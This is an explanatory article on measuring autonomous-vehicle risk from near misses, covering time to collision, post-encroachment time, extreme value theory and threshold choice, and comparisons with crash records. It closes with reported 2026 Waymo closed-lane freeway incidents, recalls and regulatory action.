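In a hypothetical near miss, an autonomous vehicle (AV) is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m from the path of a cyclist who has just entered its lane and needs 2.5 seconds to clear it. At a steady speed, the AV would reach the cyclist's path in 2.0 seconds, so the time to collision (TTC) is 2.0 seconds. To stop before that path, it would have to brake at 15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s². The AV brakes at 5 m/s² for one second, which slows it to 10 m/s, and then holds that speed. It reaches the path after 2.75 seconds and passes behind the cyclist with a post-encroachment time (PET) of 0.25 seconds.

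The AV was on course to hit the cyclist only for the first 0.7 seconds, when the time to collision never fell below 1.8 seconds. Under the 1.5-second limit that Katrakazas and colleagues used, this encounter doesn't count as a near miss. The braking needed was also well within what a car can do on a dry road. Only the post-encroachment time shows that the AV missed the cyclist by a quarter of a second, and nobody can calculate it until the encounter is over.

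TTC and the braking needed can also rank encounters in opposite orders:

| Encounter | TTC | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| Creeping forward in a queue: 2 m gap, closing at 2 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| Approaching stationary traffic: 60 m gap, closing at 30 m/s | 2.0 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| Tailgating at 30 m/s: 10 m gap, not closing | none | 0 |

The queue is the most urgent encounter by TTC, although gentle braking is enough there. In the second row, a car that can brake at 6.5 m/s² at most will crash unless it swerves. Neither measure indicates any risk in the third encounter. *Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that TTC is undefined when the gap isn't closing, and that researchers combine several measures to get around this.

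One fix is the *modified* TTC, which accounts for acceleration. If the car in front of the tailgater brakes at 6 m/s², the modified TTC is √(2 × 10 / 6), or 1.8 seconds, even though the two speeds are equal at that instant.

Counting near misses also requires a limit for how close is too close. Formosa, Quddus and colleagues found in *A New Modelling Approach for Predicting Vehicle-based Safety Threats* that these limits vary a lot between studies, for reasons the studies don't document well. Two fleets' near-miss counts are therefore comparable only if both use the same measure and the same limit.

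Most measures also ignore how bad the collision would have been. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues multiply the probability of a collision by the energy that the vehicle would absorb:

risk = p × ½ m_s × (m_n / (m_s + m_n))² × (relative speed)²

where m_s is the mass of the vehicle itself and m_n the mass of the other one. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a 1,500 kg car would absorb 68 kJ from a 30-tonne lorry and 19 kJ from a car like itself. They designed the formula for motorways. Like Damerow and colleagues' energy measure, it would badly understate the harm to a pedestrian.

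One method gave results generally consistent with time to collision (TTC) on three recorded near-crashes and in some simulations. This agreement suggests that the calculations are correct, but it isn't evidence that either measure predicts crashes.

### Extrapolating to contact

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics for events more extreme than any on record. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from a few decades of river levels. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crashes from near misses:

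1. Choose a threshold u, such as a PET of 1 second, and keep only the n encounters that were closer than that.
2. Calculate the excess of each one, y = u − PET.
3. Fit the *generalised Pareto distribution* to the excesses: P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).
4. Extend the curve to contact. A PET of zero means an excess of u, so the expected number of crashes is n × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how widely the excesses spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at an excess of σ/|ξ|, and anything closer has zero probability under the model. This distribution is used because, for a wide range of quantities, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow it, whatever the rest of the data look like.

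Here is an invented example. In a year of video from one junction, 2,000 encounters have a PET below 1.5 seconds, and the best fit is σ = 0.30 and ξ = −0.10. The bracket is 1 − 0.10 × 1.5 / 0.30 = 0.5, and 0.5 to the power of 10 is about 0.00098. Multiplying by 2,000 gives 2.0 crashes a year. Other thresholds give other answers for the same junction:

| Threshold | Encounters below it | σ | ξ | Estimated crashes per year |
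|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 2,000 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 s | 320 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 s | 100 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 1.6 |

The estimate falls by a factor of 20 and then rises by a factor of 16. A loose threshold includes ordinary crossings, which have little to do with crashes, while a strict one leaves too few encounters to estimate ξ precisely. With 100 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, and changing ξ by that much in either direction, with σ unchanged, gives estimates from 0.4 to 3.2 crashes a year. In the middle row, changing ξ from −0.20 to −0.26 would make the curve end before contact, so the model would give crashes a probability of zero.

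Analysts have traditionally chosen the threshold for extreme near misses by looking at plots. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of traffic conflict extremes*, a study of rear-end near misses at four junctions with traffic lights, tried thresholds that kept the most extreme 5% to 20%. A newer approach estimates the threshold together with the model's other parameters. *Bayesian hybrid gamma-GPD model* fits one distribution to ordinary near misses and a generalised Pareto distribution to extreme ones, and estimates the threshold as the point where they meet. At three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, this gave better crash estimates than choosing the threshold from plots. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) compares five distributions for ordinary near misses, including the normal and lognormal.

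An alternative avoids the threshold by taking the single worst encounter in each block of time. Ali, Haque and Washington (2022) used each cycle of a traffic light as a block, with automated video analysis covering 444 cycles and 2,915 rear-end near misses. This approach discards the second-worst encounter in a cycle, even if it was closer than the worst one in most other cycles. Orsini reports in a poster that the two approaches performed about equally well overall on motorway data, but that the threshold approach uses more of the data, which can be crucial when the observation period is short.

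### Adding traffic conditions

Many of these models are Bayesian networks with continuous variables, though their developers call them hierarchical models. Arrows run from a distribution shared by all the junctions to each junction's own σ and ξ, and from those to the near misses recorded there. Data from the other junctions can then help estimate σ and ξ for a junction with few near misses, much as similar columns in a probability table can help fill in a nearly empty one.

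The four-junction study also used traffic conditions as parent nodes: traffic volume, how tightly the arriving cars were bunched, and two measures of the wave of braking that runs back through a queue. An AV could use such a model to raise its estimate of the risk at a junction when the queue is long, before any car has done anything dangerous.

Formosa and colleagues, at Loughborough University and Imperial College London, tested how extra inputs affect a neural network that predicts near misses. They gave versions of the network different combinations of closeness measures, vehicle motion and traffic data from the road. In road experiments, adding inputs increased the models' sensitivity, the share of near misses they caught. A separate check for whether any part of another vehicle was on course to hit any part of the car kept false alarms low.

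These tests need care because the same closeness measure can both define a near miss and serve as an input to the model. If a near miss is a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds and the model's inputs include a TTC of 1.6 seconds and falling, predicting the near miss is easy. Orsini's motorway model has less of this problem. It predicts whether a five-minute interval will be unsafe, and its 12 candidate predictors include traffic volume, the volume of heavy vehicles, speed and how much speeds vary. But it can't identify which of the cars around an AV is the dangerous one.

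### Comparisons with crash counts

*A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework* (2026) compares four estimates of pedestrian crashes, all based on near misses, with the crash record. The record shows 0.571 crashes a year, and the estimates are 1.903, 0.572, 0.571 and 0.169. The highest is more than three times the recorded rate and the lowest is 70% below it.

Two of the estimates are very close to the recorded rate, but that rate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.156 to 1.463, which is what four crashes in seven years would give. With one crash more or fewer, the recorded rate would have been 0.71 or 0.43, and the same two estimates would have been off by 20% or 33%. The record is enough to rule out the estimate of 1.903, but not to show which of the other three is most accurate, even though the largest of them is more than three times the smallest.

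The crash record that Ali and colleagues had for comparison was also short, with nine crashes from 2015 to 2019. That is 1.8 a year, but the true rate could be from 0.8 to 3.4. Pooling twenty junctions with four crashes each would give 80 crashes, enough to check a predicted total to within about 25%.

*A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that the performance of models with a single near-miss measure depends on which measure they use. Models that combined two measures predicted crashes better when they used encounters beyond a threshold that adapts to conditions than when they used only the worst encounter in each block.

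Being free to choose the measure and the threshold makes it easy to get a good match by accident. In the invented example above, three reasonable thresholds gave estimates between 0.1 and 2.0 crashes a year, and a researcher who already knew the crash count could pick the threshold that gave the closest estimate. In a fair comparison, researchers choose the measure and threshold before looking up the crashes, preferably at junctions they didn't use to make that choice.

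### Do near misses and crashes have the same causes?

Extrapolating from near misses to crashes requires assuming that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. According to Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues, the field's underlying hypothesis is that conflicts and crashes lie on one continuum, so the frequent mild events predict the rare severe ones. They consider this link proven in theory and practice, though with limitations. Orsini cites the traffic researcher Andrew Tarko's similar view that conflicts come before crashes rather than being an alternative outcome of the encounter.

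In a trivial sense this must be right, because two vehicles can't touch without first getting close. But most near misses end safely because someone brakes or swerves, whereas many crashes happen because nobody saw the danger. If those are different kinds of encounter, the total number of near misses can be a terrible guide. Suppose a fleet has two kinds in a year:

| | Near misses before an update | After | Chance that each becomes a crash |
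|---|---|---|---|
| Tight merges | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pedestrians detected late | 100 | 200 | 1 in 20 |
| **Expected crashes** | **5.1** | **10.05** | |

The software update cuts near misses by almost half but nearly doubles crashes. An engineer who fitted one curve to all the near misses would conclude that the update was a success. Fitting each kind of near miss separately would show the increase in crashes, so a Bayesian network with a node for the cause has an advantage over a single extrapolation. However, the second kind is difficult to fit because it has only 100 or 200 cases.

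A further problem is that AVs react faster than people. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m apart. The one in front brakes at 6.5 m/s², and the one behind brakes just as hard after a delay. A person who takes a second to react needs a gap of 20 m, so they hit the car in front at a relative speed of 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). An AV that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only 4 m and stops with 6 m to spare. A curve fitted to human drivers would therefore overstate the AV's risk at the same gap.

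Fitting the curve to the AV's own near misses can understate the risk. If the planner never accepts a post-encroachment time below 0.8 seconds, recorded encounters will cluster just above that value, and the fitted curve may stop well short of contact, giving collisions no probability. But the planner's limit doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the sensors haven't detected. Late detection can leave too little time to avoid a collision, even if the AV brakes 0.2 seconds afterwards. The AV's fast reactions also don't help the driver behind, who may need a full second to respond when it stops hard.

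In my example the engineer could separate the cases by hand, but near misses in a real log aren't labeled by cause. The comparisons with crash records suggest that near misses can predict crashes to the right order of magnitude where the same kinds of drivers keep meeting at the same kinds of junctions. Those comparisons cover only human drivers, however. To extend the result to AVs, a company would have to publish near misses and crashes by cause, along with miles driven, all for the same software.

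### Serious events without a near miss

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame the week before the report, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had already halted them in California once that year.

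*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The company reported no collisions or injuries, so the events don't add to a crash count. They may not add to a near-miss count either, because a car in an empty closed lane isn't approaching anyone and so has no time to collision (TTC), no post-encroachment time (PET) and no need to brake. The danger is that someone could have been in the lane.

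A risk calculation has to include that possibility. Eleven events in 40 days is a rate of 100 a year. If one in 500 such events killed a worker (an invented figure), the fleet would kill one every five years. Eleven events without a collision are far too few to check that figure, because they are compatible with a collision probability of up to 24% per event. The 24% limit also assumes that the events are independent, which is doubtful for the three that happened on the same day.

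The cars had done this before. The Washington Times (2026) reported six events in the Phoenix area in April and seven cars driving between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In a decision network, the first is an error in the probability that the lane is closed. The second could be an error in the losses, if the network assigns too small a loss to entering a closed lane compared with hitting a nearby car. Better cone detection wouldn't fix that second error.

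Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The autumn events therefore happened after the fix. Counting entries into closed lanes exposed the problem within months, whereas counting worker injuries might have taken years.

Engineers can include such events in a Bayesian network as outcomes in their own right. A node for "enters a closed lane" would have parents for whether the software recognises the closure and whether another hazard is pushing the car towards it. To test the node, engineers need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly, just as they need the number of miles driven to calculate a crash rate. If the software doesn't recognise a closure, its log may show an ordinary drive, so the count of failures depends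 on reports from police, road workers, passengers and staff who review the video.

Regulators already treat some of these events as violations whether or not anyone gets hurt. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules under which an operator can lose a permit if its AV enters an area closed off for an emergency. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports an NHTSA inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.
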